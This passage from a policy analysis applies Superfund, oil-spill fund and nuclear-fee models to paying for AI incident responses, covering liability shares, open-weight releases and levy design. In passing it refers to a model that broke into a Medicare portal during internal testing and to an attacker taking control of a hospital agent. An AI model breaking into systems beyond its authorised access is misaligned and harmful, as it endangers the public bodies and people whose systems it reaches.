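The government does not have to show that a particular company's waste leaked. According to EPA, it only has to show that the company sent waste of the same type to a site where there was a leak or the threat of one. Without this rule, a company could often escape liability by pointing out that nobody can tell one firm's solvent from another's once both are in the groundwater.

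The defences are narrow. A company avoids liability if it proves that the release resulted solely from an act of God, an act of war, or the conduct of a third party with whom it had no contract. To use the third-party defence, it must also show that it took care and guarded against what that party might foreseeably do.

CERCLA makes responsible parties strictly liable only for the cost of the response, damage to natural resources and certain public health studies. It does not cover injuries, medical bills or damage to private property, so victims have to claim for those in other ways.

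Even so, Congress later decided that the law held some people liable who should not have been. In 1996 it protected some lenders, who had worried about inheriting their borrowers' liability. In 1999 it exempted many companies that had sent scrap for recycling, partly because it was concerned that liability would discourage recycling. In 2002 it gave relief to those who had contributed only tiny quantities of waste and to some innocent landowners. An AI law with equally broad liability would probably need similar exemptions for university laboratories and hobbyists, and legislators would do better to include them from the start.

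### Dividing the cost of a cleanup

A company that pays more than its share can sue the other responsible parties for contribution. The court then divides the cost as it thinks fair. Judges most often consider how much of the contamination each party caused, the amount and type of its waste, how much it was to blame, and how much it benefited from the disposal.

A company that settles with the government is protected from contribution suits over the matters in the settlement, although it can still sue others. Its payment reduces what the others owe. If it pays less than its share, those who haven't settled have to cover the difference, which gives each company a reason to settle early.

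A company can sometimes avoid joint liability by showing a reasonable way to divide the harm. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court let two railways pay 9% of the cost of cleaning up a chemical distributor's site in California, part of which they had leased to the distributor. The trial judge had multiplied their share of the land (19%) by the share of the time they had leased it out (45%) and the share of the contamination from the relevant chemicals (about two-thirds). That came to roughly 6%, which he raised by half to 9% to allow for error.

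In the same case, the government argued that Shell had arranged for the disposal of pesticide by selling it to the distributor, knowing that some spilled during deliveries. The Court disagreed, because Shell had meant to sell a useful product, not to get rid of waste. A developer that sells access to a model, knowing that a few customers will misuse it, is in much the same position. A law that copied CERCLA's four classes might not cover developers, so an AI statute should name them explicitly.

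### Sites with nobody to bill

If the responsible parties have disappeared or have no money, their part of the cost is called an "orphan share". The government can still collect it from any solvent company that is jointly liable for the site. If there is none, the Superfund trust fund can pay, provided Congress approves the spending.

Industry originally supplied most of the trust fund's money. Oil companies paid a tax of 9.7 cents a barrel (Congressional Research Service, 2021), chemical companies paid taxes on their raw materials, and many corporations paid a special income tax. All three taxes expired at the end of 1995. The fund peaked at $3.8 billion in 1996 and then ran out of money because Congress refused to renew the taxes, according to SEJ's *Obama, EPA To Push for Restoration of Superfund Petrochemical Tax*. General taxpayers made up part of the shortfall for the next quarter-century.

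According to EPA (2025), Congress restored the chemical taxes from July 2022 at double the old rates, so the tax on a ton of chlorine rose from $2.70 to $5.40. A petroleum tax of 16.4 cents a barrel followed in January 2023, but Congress did not bring back the corporate income tax. The chemical taxes may not last. In early 2025, Republicans in both houses introduced bills to repeal them. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby group, says the taxes put American manufacturers at a disadvantage.

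Chemistry World reported that the chemical taxes were expected to raise $14.4 billion in ten years, while the national list of the worst sites had about 1,300 entries. That is about $11 million per site, and a campaigner from the US Public Interest Research Group told the magazine it would not be enough. The fund does not need to cover every site, because responsible companies pay for many of them. But some sites had already been neglected for years because EPA lacked the money to deal with them, according to Law360 (2021).

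Legal costs have been another weakness. RAND Corporation researchers found that in the 1980s insurers spent 88% of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs, much of it in disputes with their own customers over what their policies covered. For a group of very large industrial firms, the figure was 21%. These numbers are old and come from a period when courts were still working out what the law meant, but an AI law would go through a similar period.

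An AI incident would usually involve fewer parties than an old landfill, where hundreds of companies may have dumped waste over decades. But the bill may be much smaller too. If a response cost A$1.5 million, as in the illustration of Australia's Medicare investigation, a dispute among four companies over their shares could easily cost more than the response did. A statute could set standard shares for small incidents, so that costs are divided case by case only for large ones.

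### The East Palestine derailment

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Within weeks, EPA used its CERCLA powers to order the company to clean up the contamination, and warned that if the company refused, the agency would do the work itself and seek triple the cost. The government sued the company in March.

In May 2024 the Justice Department and EPA announced a proposed settlement with Norfolk Southern worth more than $310 million. The railway agreed to repay the government $57.1 million for past cleanup costs and to repay future costs (Fox Business, *Norfolk Southern agrees to pay $15M civil penalty*). EPA estimated past and future cleanup costs under the agreement at $235 million (Insurance Journal, 2024). The settlement also included a $15 million civil penalty and a $25 million health programme for residents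 (Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co*).

The railway spent far more on its own cleanup work than on repaying the government. It put its environmental response and cleanup costs at about $780 million, according to Railpace's *Norfolk Southern Reaches Agreement to Resolve Federal East Palestine Derailment Claims*, almost 14 times the past government costs it agreed to repay. EPA's power to order a company to do the work therefore probably saved taxpayers more than its power to recover costs afterward. Besides ordering a developer to stop an agent, an AI regulator with the same power could order it to search its records or pay for independent testing. OpenAI took on that search voluntarily after the Medicare breach, but another developer might not.

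Flagstaff, by contrast, recovered nothing after the 1981 derailment there. CERCLA was already in force, but it would probably not have helped, because it excludes petroleum and natural gas products. The scope of an AI statute could matter just as much. If it covered only cyberattacks, for example, a city that evacuated its schools after an AI-generated bomb threat could not use it to recover its costs.

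Victims had to settle separately. In September 2024 a judge approved a $600 million agreement between the railway and people who lived within 20 miles of the derailment (Funk, 2024, *Judge approves $600 million settlement for residents near fiery Ohio derailment*). Unlike the developer in the hypothetical case, Norfolk Southern could pay both the government and the residents, so neither had to take less because of the other.

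### Does strict liability prevent spills?

Many American states have their own versions of Superfund, adopted at different times. Some made polluters strictly liable and others did not, so researchers could test whether strict liability makes companies more careful. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents waiting to happen*, compared unintended pollution releases across states and over time, using data from 1987 to 1995.

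A simple comparison of states with and without strict liability would be misleading, because a state that has many spills may be more likely to pass a strict law. Strict liability could then look useless, or even harmful, when it was helping. The researchers therefore modelled each state's choice of law along with its spills, and found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. The finding is encouraging, but it depends a good deal on how well they modelled the states' choices, since the effect did not appear without that step.

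Strict liability also affected large and small firms differently. In an earlier paper, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin found that small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine in states with strict liability. Strict liability did not help explain the number of spills of some other chemicals, such as halogenated solvents.

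One explanation is that small firms specialise in risky work because they have less to lose. Large companies may even hand the work to them to avoid liability. A 2001 version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* partly supports this explanation. It suggests that small firms may have moved into riskier processes, but notes that their number had not necessarily grown.

Shortage of cash may matter as well as limited liability. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that American firms had more spills during and after years of low cash flow. Spills were unrelated to future cash flow, which suggests that low cash flow leads to spills rather than the reverse. Two natural experiments, in which firms unexpectedly gained or lost money, also suggested this.

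If AI companies behave similarly, strict liability would improve the behaviour of the largest developers most. A start-up short of money might still cut back on testing. A large developer might also let a small deployer run its riskiest products and take the blame when they fail. Joint and several liability makes that arrangement less attractive, because the government can still bill the developer for the full cost.

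### Frazier's AI Superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund* (2024), Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposed a state law under which AI companies would help pay the public costs of harm their products cause. For example, if cyberattacks rose and investigators could trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI, the developers of the models involved would pay part of the cost of the public recovery effort.

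He took the idea from Vermont's 2024 climate law, which charges the largest fossil fuel companies part of the cost of adapting to climate change. He thought dividing the bill might be easier than people expected, because a handful of companies had released the most advanced models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models, which are large models with many uses.

Frazier considers the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay. A carmaker does not pay for an accident that was entirely the driver's fault, but it does pay if the car was defective. He thinks a developer that cannot make its model resist seriously harmful misuse should not release it. He would also charge companies whose rapid adoption of AI puts people out of work, a charge that goes well beyond the cost of an emergency.

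Frazier calls it "a big assumption" that anyone could trace a meaningful share of cyberattacks to AI, and he thinks the scheme will work only if officials can determine each company's share fairly and accurately. He advised other states to watch Vermont before writing an AI law.

His list of four companies left out Anthropic, whose Claude model attackers misused the following year. A longer list would not solve the more basic problem that a company's size is a poor measure of its share of the harm. Dividing climate costs by emissions makes some sense because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect whichever company's oil it came from. With AI, one criminal with a capable agent does more harm than a million people asking a chatbot for recipes.

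Dividing the bill by size would also do little to make developers more careful. In the hypothetical case, the $22 million safety measure lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point, which reduces expected response costs by $3 million a year. A developer that had to pay 40% of every response bill, whoever caused the incident, would save only $1.2 million of that. It would also have to help pay for incidents caused by less careful rivals. Frazier's approach could be a reasonable way to raise money when nobody can identify the source of the harm, but it should not replace a direct claim against a known source.

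### Climate Superfund laws in court

Vermont passed the first climate Superfund law after catastrophic floods in 2023. New York followed in December 2024 with a plan to collect $75 billion over 25 years. The state would charge companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024, each in proportion to its share, and would not have to prove fault.

Federal judges have ruled twice against New York's climate Superfund law. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal air pollution law overrides it, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026). She relied on an earlier decision against New York City, which had sued energy companies to recover climate costs, and found the two attempts "nearly identical". She added that demanding payment from any foreign producer would interfere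 with federal control of foreign affairs. Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again* reported that a second judge ruled against the law on 23 September. New York is appealing, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026).

A federal court in Vermont heard two challenges in March 2026 and had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act*. The Supreme Court could settle much of the question first. On 5 October it heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, in which a Colorado county is suing oil companies over climate damage. Winters (2026) reported in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* that the ruling may not come until next spring and could end every state's attempt to make fossil fuel companies pay for climate costs. Lawmakers in several other states told Winters that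 they still wanted to pass their own Superfund laws.

A state AI law would not necessarily fail for the same reasons. The New York rulings depend on the Clean Air Act, and no federal law covers AI as thoroughly. But Congress could pass one, and a state that relied on AI payments might then lose them.

A state would also have a stronger legal position if it billed for a particular incident. New York wanted to charge companies for emissions worldwide. A law that let a state recover what it spent restoring its own water system would be more like an ordinary claim for damage, even if the developer was foreign. Maryland, for instance, reached a settlement over the Baltimore bridge with the *Dali*'s owner and operator, which are based in Singapore. An AI Superfund that charged the whole industry for a general rise in cyberattacks would be closer to New York's law and more open to the same objections.

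### Incidents and models from before the law

Retroactive liability raises money, but it can't make anyone more careful about something they have already done. Holding a company liable under CERCLA in 1985 could not change how it had disposed of waste in 1965. The argument for retroactive liability was that somebody had to pay for the old sites, and the companies that had saved money by dumping seemed a better choice than taxpayers.

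That case is weaker for AI, because there is no large stock of old damage left to clean up. Governments have already paid for most of their response to past incidents, and the sums known so far are modest. A retroactive bill for the Medicare breach might be fair, but it would probably recover only a few million dollars for Australia and lead to a long dispute.

New incidents that involve old models are a harder case. Suppose a law takes effect in 2028 and a model released in 2026 causes an incident in 2029. If the developer still runs the model on its own servers, it could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model when the law passed. Holding it liable is not really retroactive, because it chose to keep taking the risk. A developer that published the model's weights in 2026 did not have that choice, because it cannot recall the copies. For open-weight models, it would be fairer to apply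 strict liability only to those released after the law passes.

### Dividing an AI response bill

Suppose a response to an AI-assisted break-in costs $20 million. A developer trained the model, and a second company, the fine-tuner, retrained it for use in hospitals. A deployer connected it to a hospital's systems, where an attacker took control of it. A court finds the developer 40% responsible, the deployer 30%, the fine-tuner 10% and the attacker 20%. The fine-tuner has gone bankrupt and nobody can find the attacker.

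| Who bears the cost | If each party owes only its own share ($ million) | Under joint and several liability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Deployer | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuner | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker | 0 | 0 |
| Taxpayers | 6.0 | 0 |

Under joint and several liability, the government could collect the full $20 million from the developer and leave the developer to sue the deployer. The table assumes that a court would then divide the missing $6 million between the two solvent companies in proportion to their shares. Taxpayers are better off, and the companies have a reason to avoid working with partners that could not pay.

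When a criminal takes control of a model, somebody has to pay for the emergency response. Charging the developer is fairer than charging taxpayers, because the developer could at least have tested how easily an attacker could take control, while taxpayers could do nothing about it. The developer may still reasonably object to paying for a criminal's actions.

CERCLA's settlement rules would give the deployer a reason to cooperate early. If the government accepted $6 million from the deployer, it would pay $2.6 million less than in the table, and the developer would owe the remaining $14 million and could not sue the deployer for any of it. Offering such terms to whichever company first handed over its records would also help the government with the tracing problem.

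Dividing a bill weakens each company's incentive to be careful. Suppose the developer could have prevented the break-in for $15 million. Prevention would have cost less than the response, but a developer that expected to pay only $11.4 million would not have spent the money. CERCLA allows courts to consider blame, so a court can correct this by assigning a larger share to a company that skipped a worthwhile precaution. A fixed formula based on revenue or number of users would lose this advantage because it would ignore what the developer did.

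An AI law would also have to rewrite CERCLA's defences. Someone who attacks through an account on a developer's service has usually accepted its terms of use, so the developer might count as having a contract with the attacker and lose the third-party defence. It would make more sense for that defence to depend on whether the developer took reasonable steps to detect such users. The act-of-war defence could excuse developers too often, because state-sponsored groups carry out some of the most serious cyberattacks and a developer might argue that each of these was an act of war. The statute should limit that defence to armed conflict or leave it out.

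### Adding the deployer in the hypothetical case

In the hypothetical hospital and water utility case, adding the deployer, which has $500 million of assets, raises the government's recovery from $130 million to about $196 million. A trust fund could pay the remaining $104 million of the response bill as an orphan share.

The developer would be no more careful than before, because it still has only $1 billion to lose. Triple damages would make no difference, since the developer would already be bankrupt.

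The deployer's incentive does change, because with $500 million at stake it would spend up to $5 million a year to reduce the chance of an incident by one percentage point. That could be enough to limit which hospital systems the agent can reach or to hire someone to watch it. If a precaution like this works as well as the developer's $22 million measure, the deployer should be the one to take it. The extra liability is therefore worth having, even though it doesn't change the developer's behaviour.

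After a smaller incident, making the deployer liable as well can reduce what the developer owes. In the $20 million break-in, the developer would owe the full amount if it were the only liable party, but $11.4 million if it shared the bill with the deployer. A legislature should therefore make deployers liable because they can prevent some incidents themselves, and should not expect this to put more pressure on developers.

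### Open-weight releases

CERCLA's rule of evidence would make it easier to bill the developer of an open-weight model. Under EPA's approach, the government would only have to find a copy of the model on the attacker's computer, without proving that it had made the attack possible. But the developer has no say in who downloads the model, whereas a chemical company chose where to send its waste, or at least chose the firm that took it there. An attacker may also have several models on the same computer.

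Strict, joint and several liability could make such a developer pay for attacks by strangers for as long as copies of the model existed. Frazier answers that a company should not release a model it cannot make safe. That is reasonable for a model that would seriously help someone make a weapon, but it goes too far for most others, because almost any capable model can help a criminal somewhere. A developer that earns nothing from a free model would have little reason to release it if that meant unlimited liability, and researchers and small companies that rely on free models would lose them.

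A version of the third-party defence would fit better. The developer would not be liable for a stranger's attack if it had tested the model for dangerous abilities before release and the results had not been bad enough to withhold it. It would remain fully liable for incidents on its own servers. Congress similarly exempted recyclers to avoid discouraging recycling.

The exemption would need limits, because otherwise a company could avoid liability for a risky model by publishing its weights and letting a small affiliate run it. The law could deny the exemption to a developer that owns the deployer or earns money from its service. When a careful developer has no such connection and the attacker is unknown or unable to pay, the response cost becomes an orphan share.

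## Oil-spill funds and other response funds paid for by an industry

Responding to an AI incident could often leave an orphan share, as cleaning up old toxic waste sites does under Superfund. This is the part of the cost owed by parties that no longer exist or cannot pay. An industry fund can cover it without using general taxes. Companies pay a levy before any incident, responders draw on the money as soon as one happens, and the government then tries to recover what was spent from whoever was responsible.

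The main American example is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress set up in 1986. No tax went into it until January 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 gave the fund most of its present rules, and the Coast Guard runs it.

### From the barrel to the cleanup crew

Until the end of 2025, refineries paid 9 cents into the fund for each barrel of crude oil they received, and importers paid the same on petroleum products, according to NEFI's *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025). Argus Media, an energy news service, reported that refineries and importers usually passed the tax on to their customers. At $60 a barrel, the tax is 0.15% of the price. The tax therefore shifted the cost of spills from taxpayers to people who use oil, and probably barely reduced oil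 companies' profits.

When oil from an unknown source appears in a harbour, the federal official in charge of the response, called the on-scene coordinator, opens an account for the spill with a spending ceiling and can hire contractors the same day. The money comes from an emergency reserve of $50 million a year, which the Coast Guard can spend without further approval from Congress. If the reserve runs low, the Coast Guard can take up to $100 million more from the main fund and notify Congress afterwards. OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery* lists an advance of $45 million for cleanups in fiscal 2026. OpenOMB also lists an advance for the long cleanup after an explosion at Smitty's Supply in August 2025.

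The US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund is much harder to use than the oil fund, because responders have to wait for a cabinet secretary's declaration. The oil fund also covers a substantial threat of a spill, so responders can act before any oil reaches the water.

Other federal agencies that help can charge their costs to the same account if they keep records of staff hours and equipment. A state governor can ask for up to $250,000 for immediate work, and states can claim larger sums later. People and businesses that lose money normally have to ask the spiller for compensation first. If the spiller refuses or has not settled after 90 days, they can claim from the fund, which then takes over their right to seek compensation from the spiller.

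The oil-spill fund reserves its last $30 million for removing oil, according to *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*, Athena Tax's copy of the statute. An AI fund that paid victims as well as responders would need a much larger reserve. In the hypothetical case of the hospitals and water utilities, $2 billion of losses other than response costs could empty a fund before the next emergency.

### Billing the spiller

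Under the Oil Pollution Act, whoever owns or operates the ship or facility is strictly liable for the cleanup, for damage to natural resources and for certain economic losses. The defences resemble Superfund's, but the Act also limits what a spiller owes. The limit set in 2023 for a large double-hulled tanker was $2,500 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size), so a tanker of 80,000 gross tons would owe at most $200 million for cleanup and damages together. For an offshore oil platform, the Act limits only the damages, and the operator owes the whole cost of the cleanup.

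A spiller can do the work itself under the coordinator's direction. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) explains that a spiller that pays more than its limit can ask the fund for the difference. Other oil users then pay the costs of a very large spill that exceed the limit.

The limit does not apply if the spiller caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety rule. It also does not apply if the spiller fails to report the spill, refuses reasonable cooperation or disobeys a cleanup order without good reason. A legislature that capped AI developers' liability should copy these conditions. A developer that delayed reporting a breach, as OpenAI did in Australia, would then risk losing its cap.

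The threat of losing the cap would do little to encourage reporting of small incidents. A developer with a $200 million cap would owe the full bill for a $3 million response whether or not it reported the breach. It would still need a discount for early notice, or a penalty for silence, to give it a reason to report.

Ships of more than 300 gross tons must also carry a certificate showing that their owners can pay up to their liability limit. Most owners rely on an insurer or another guarantor, and the government can claim directly from that guarantor. The Coast Guard can detain a ship without a certificate or keep it out of port. The fund therefore seldom has to recover costs below the limit from an owner with no assets. An AI fund that relied on a levy alone would not have this protection.

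### A $10 billion balance and an expired tax

The oil fund has more money than it has ever needed for a single spill. The Congressional Research Service found that its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024. A year later it had reached $10.25 billion, according to the White House budget request.

The IRS, the US tax agency, confirmed in January 2026 that the 9-cent tax had expired on 31 December 2025. Congress does not appear to have renewed it. According to The Tax Adviser, an accounting magazine, Congress may still do so, because it has revived the tax twice before. The tax had lapsed from the end of 1994 until 2006 and again during 2019.

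The fund can manage without the tax for now. The White House figures for fiscal 2025 show where its money came from:

| Income in fiscal 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Interest | 349 |
| Tax on oil | 332 |
| Fines and penalties | 68 |
| Costs recovered from spillers | 12 |

Congress appropriated only $176 million from the fund that year, about half of what the fund earned in interest. The administration expects the balance to rise to $10.9 billion by the end of fiscal 2027 with no new tax. The $12 million from spillers understates what they paid, because it excludes what they spent directly on cleanups.

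The law caps the fund's spending on any single incident at $1.5 billion, and the present balance would cover almost seven spills of that size. A bigger balance would therefore not help much with one enormous spill. If the fund is meant to cope with a catastrophe, raising the cap should take priority over raising the tax.

Some of the fund's beneficiaries have never paid into it. The IRS decided in 2011 that crude oil from oil sands was exempt from the tax, although the fund pays to clean it up. Cargo ships carry large amounts of fuel and can cause serious spills, but they don't pay either. An AI levy would have similar gaps if it charged only companies that sell access to chatbots while its fund paid for incidents involving robots or privately run models.

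A large balance also attracts other uses. Maritime spill programmes received $60 million of the $176 million appropriated in 2025. Another $45 million went to the Coast Guard's general accounts, $30 million to pipeline safety, and $21 million to inland spills. The remaining $20 million went to research and to the Denali Commission, a federal agency that works in rural Alaska. Most of this spending relates to oil, and much of it is sensible spending on readiness. But a company that thought it was paying for cleanups might be surprised by how much of its tax paid for an agency's ordinary running costs.

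Governments would be more tempted to divert money from an AI fund, because it could plausibly pay for almost any government computer upgrade. The law should list what the fund covers and end collection once the balance reaches a fixed target. Readiness spending should have a separate account, so that it does not drain the emergency money when budgets are tight.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The well below it, which BP operated, released more than 100 million gallons of oil. The Coast Guard began spending from the emergency reserve at once, but the reserve was much too small. In June Congress allowed the Coast Guard to take repeated advances of up to $100 million each for this one spill.

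The Coast Guard repeatedly billed BP and its partners for the government's work, and BP repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. BP also hired many of the responders itself and agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. At the time, the law limited an offshore operator's liability for damages to $75 million, but BP said it would not rely on the limit. The limit probably would not have protected BP anyway, since a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent. In 2016 BP agreed to repay further government costs as part of a settlement of more than $20 billion.

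The fund's cap on a single incident was $1 billion at the time. The Congressional Research Service puts payments by BP and the other responsible parties at about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. The cap did not stop the response, because money the companies spent directly did not count towards it.

The fund's own spending did count toward the cap, even after BP had repaid it. Congress's auditors warned that the fund could hit the cap while BP was still paying the fund's bills, and suggested that Congress subtract the repayments. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake, so its cap should apply to spending minus recoveries. Suppose an AI fund with a cap of $300 million per incident spends the full amount and gets $200 million back from the developer. If the law doesn't subtract the repayment, responders who discover another infected network six months later cannot draw on the fund, although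 it has the money.

BP's ability to pay mattered more than the design of the fund. A small driller would have gone bankrupt within weeks, leaving the fund to pay up to $1 billion and other people to bear most of the losses. Other liable companies might have covered some of those losses, but the fund would have been nearly empty. An AI fund would similarly add to what a solvent developer can pay, but would be a poor substitute for that money after a disaster.

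The fund is due to receive $76 million a year until 2031 from a civil penalty settlement over the Deepwater Horizon spill. Australia's planned AI penalties could also finance a response fund if the law sent the money there instead of to the treasury.

### Why tanker spills became rarer

Worldwide, tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine in the 1980s, eight in the 1990s, three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an organisation that shipowners pay to give technical advice on spills. The biggest drop came before the Oil Pollution Act, so the law can't explain most of the long decline. The later drop also happened in countries the law did not cover.

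Tankers also spilled far less in American waters after 1990 than before, but Congress had changed several things at once. It increased liability, required proof of financial responsibility and demanded better emergency plans. New tankers had to have double hulls, and owners had to retire older single-hulled ships over the next quarter-century. Yip, Talley and Jin analysed US accident data in 2011 and found that double hulls reduced the average spill size by 62% for tankers and 20% for tank barges.

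International rules also began requiring double hulls in the 1990s, and navigation improved. Exxon spent around $2 billion cleaning up the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and seeing that cost would have made other tanker owners more careful even if Congress had done nothing.

The oil-spill fund's tax probably had almost no effect on spills. A refinery paid the same 9 cents a barrel whether its oil arrived in a safe tanker or a dangerous one, and the shipowner paid nothing. Liability and double hulls are much better explanations for the decline in spills. An AI levy would likewise raise money for emergencies, but legislators who want fewer emergencies would have to rely on liability and safety rules.

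### Collecting the money after a spill

Most other coastal countries use a different system, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which the United States has not joined. The shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit based on the size of the ship, and must have insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo. If that is not enough, the main international fund pays further compensation, up to a total of 203 million special drawing rights, a unit whose value depends on several major currencies. A supplementary fund raises the maximum total to 750 million for the countries that have joined it.

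Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year pay into these funds in proportion to the amount they receive. The funds keep some working capital, but they collect most of the money for a major spill after it happens, when they can estimate the claims. If there are no large spills, companies pay very little. Legislators also have less to divert, because the funds don't build up a $10 billion balance.

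The disadvantage is that the money can arrive slowly. A government usually pays for its own cleanup and then submits a claim, so it needs cash available. The system also depends on governments reporting how much oil each company received, and some have reported late or not at all. An AI fund that collected money after an incident would need to obtain reliable figures on each company's revenue or computing beforehand, because companies would have a strong incentive to underreport them afterwards.

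The limits can also be far too low. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the compensation available was about €171.5 million, a fraction of the damage. The fund at first paid claimants only 15% of their established losses, so that early claimants would not use up the money before others were paid.

France dealt with a similar shortage after the *Erika* spill of 1999 by agreeing to be paid only after private claimants and local authorities. South Korea later did the same after the *Hebei Spirit* spill. Both governments spent public money so that fishermen and hoteliers would receive more. An AI fund could automatically pay victims before the government.

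### Nuclear plants and the cost of readiness

American nuclear power companies pay a fee that funds federal oversight of emergency planning around their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took over checking whether states and counties could protect people living near a plant. Its staff review evacuation plans, help train local responders and evaluate a full exercise around each plant every two years. Congress requires FEMA to charge the plants at least the full expected cost of this programme for the following year.

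Each nuclear plant site pays a flat fee plus an amount that depends on how much exercise work FEMA does there. The total has been around $35 million a year, an average of about $650,000 for each of the roughly 54 sites, which is a small expense for a nuclear plant. Many states separately charge the plants for state planning and for money the states pass on to counties. An accident would fall under a different arrangement, in which the industry shares the cost of nuclear accident insurance.

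The fee works well because the service is clearly connected to the plants. Nobody would hold a radiation evacuation drill in a county with no reactor nearby. FEMA also sets the fee to match one year's budget, so no large surplus builds up. The companies also benefit, since regulators can restrict a plant if the area around it lacks adequate emergency plans.

The costs of AI readiness are harder to assign to one industry. CISA would need round-the-clock staff even without language models, so charging AI companies for all of them would be unfair. A fee could reasonably cover staff who test developers' emergency contacts, run exercises on shutting down agents and maintain the tools for examining a model after an incident. If this took 100 specialists at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, the annual cost would be $25 million. Taxpayers would continue to pay for general cyber defence.

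The fee should go to a fixed programme that Congress approves, and companies should have no say in which staff or investigations it funds. OpenAI's voluntary fund for defending essential services is useful, but OpenAI decides how much to give and when to stop.

### What to charge: revenue, tokens or computing power

Several American politicians proposed AI taxes in 2026. The main proposals were meant to create jobs, help workers or give the public a share of AI companies' wealth, not to pay for emergency response. They are still useful here because their drafters had to decide what to tax and whom to exempt.

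The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August, would use a tax on AI to fund a new federal agency to create jobs. A company would pay the larger of two amounts, one based on the value of its tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes) and the other on its revenue from AI (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue, and rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

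The token calculation matters only for a company that gives a lot of AI away or uses it internally. At the starting rates, the token tax would be larger than the revenue tax only if the value of the company's tokens were more than one and a half times its revenue. A company with $1 billion of AI revenue and $1.2 billion of tokens would owe the larger of $30 million on revenue and $24 million on tokens, so it would pay $30 million. If it processed $2 billion of tokens, it would pay $40 million.

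Models used only inside a company can also cause emergencies. The model that broke into the Medicare portal was for OpenAI's internal testing and earned nothing from customers, so a levy on revenue would not have covered it. Casar's tax might cover such a model, depending on the wording. His office describes a tax on tokens that companies sell, while *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PolicyRisk, describes a tax on the market value of tokens they process. A response levy should be based on the tokens processed, so that it covers internal use.

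A simple count of tokens would be a bad tax base because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a developer could change its system to use fewer. Taxing the tokens' value helps, but someone has to estimate a market price for any model that isn't sold. PureSource News describes a version of Casar's proposal that would tax computing power as well as tokens, to stop companies from manipulating the count.

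A levy on computing power would have some practical advantages. Most computing power is in large data centres, which are hard to hide, and the levy would cover models in training as well as those in use. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. A company that trained a weather model might use more of it than one whose agent had access to hospital systems, and a developer that found a more efficient method would pay less without becoming any safer. Senator Elizabeth Warren's idea of taxing AI companies partly on their data centres' energy use, which Osmonbekov also describes, has the same drawback as a way to pay for a response fund.

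Revenue is the best starting point for a levy because companies already report it for tax and it is harder to manipulate than token counts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, to be redistributed in some way. According to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), Senator Brian Schatz planned a "progressive" tax on AI revenue, so the rate would presumably rise with a company's size. A response levy could apply to revenue plus the estimated market value of free and internal use. Foreign developers should pay on their sales in the country, just as the oil tax covered imports.

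The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would take half the shares of the largest AI companies for a public wealth fund. That is far more than emergency response would need. The shares would also be a poor reserve, because they could lose much of their value after a major AI accident, just when the government wanted to sell them. But the bill includes a useful check on tax evasion. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI services or equipment would have to report the purchase to the IRS, which could compare it with what the seller declared.

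### How large the fund should be

Suppose the companies paying the levy have $100 billion a year in chargeable AI revenue, and ten developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing an incident like the one in the hypothetical case. Responding would cost an average of $60 million a year (10 × 2% × $300 million). If the government recovered $130 million per incident, the fund's average net cost would be $34 million a year, or 0.034% of revenue.

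The average is not enough to set the size of the fund, because the fund would pay nothing in most years but would need $300 million within weeks in a bad year. A target of $500 million would cover one such incident and leave some money for the next. A levy of 0.25% would raise that in two years. The government could then suspend the levy until an incident reduced the balance, as the international oil funds in effect do. Casar's bill links its tax rate to unemployment, and the rate of a response levy could similarly depend on the fund's balance.

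If the ten developers' risks were independent, the chance of two or more of them having an incident in the same year would be about 1.6%. The actual chance would be higher because many developers use similar methods, so one flaw could affect several models. The fund should therefore be able to borrow from the treasury and repay it from later levies. It would need this power from its first day, before the levy had raised any money.

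In the hypothetical incident, the fund would pay $300 million at once, so public bodies would not have to cut other services or wait for a lawsuit. It would then claim the money from the developer and recover about $130 million. The other companies that pay the levy would cover the remaining $170 million. A company with a tenth of their combined revenue would pay $17 million.

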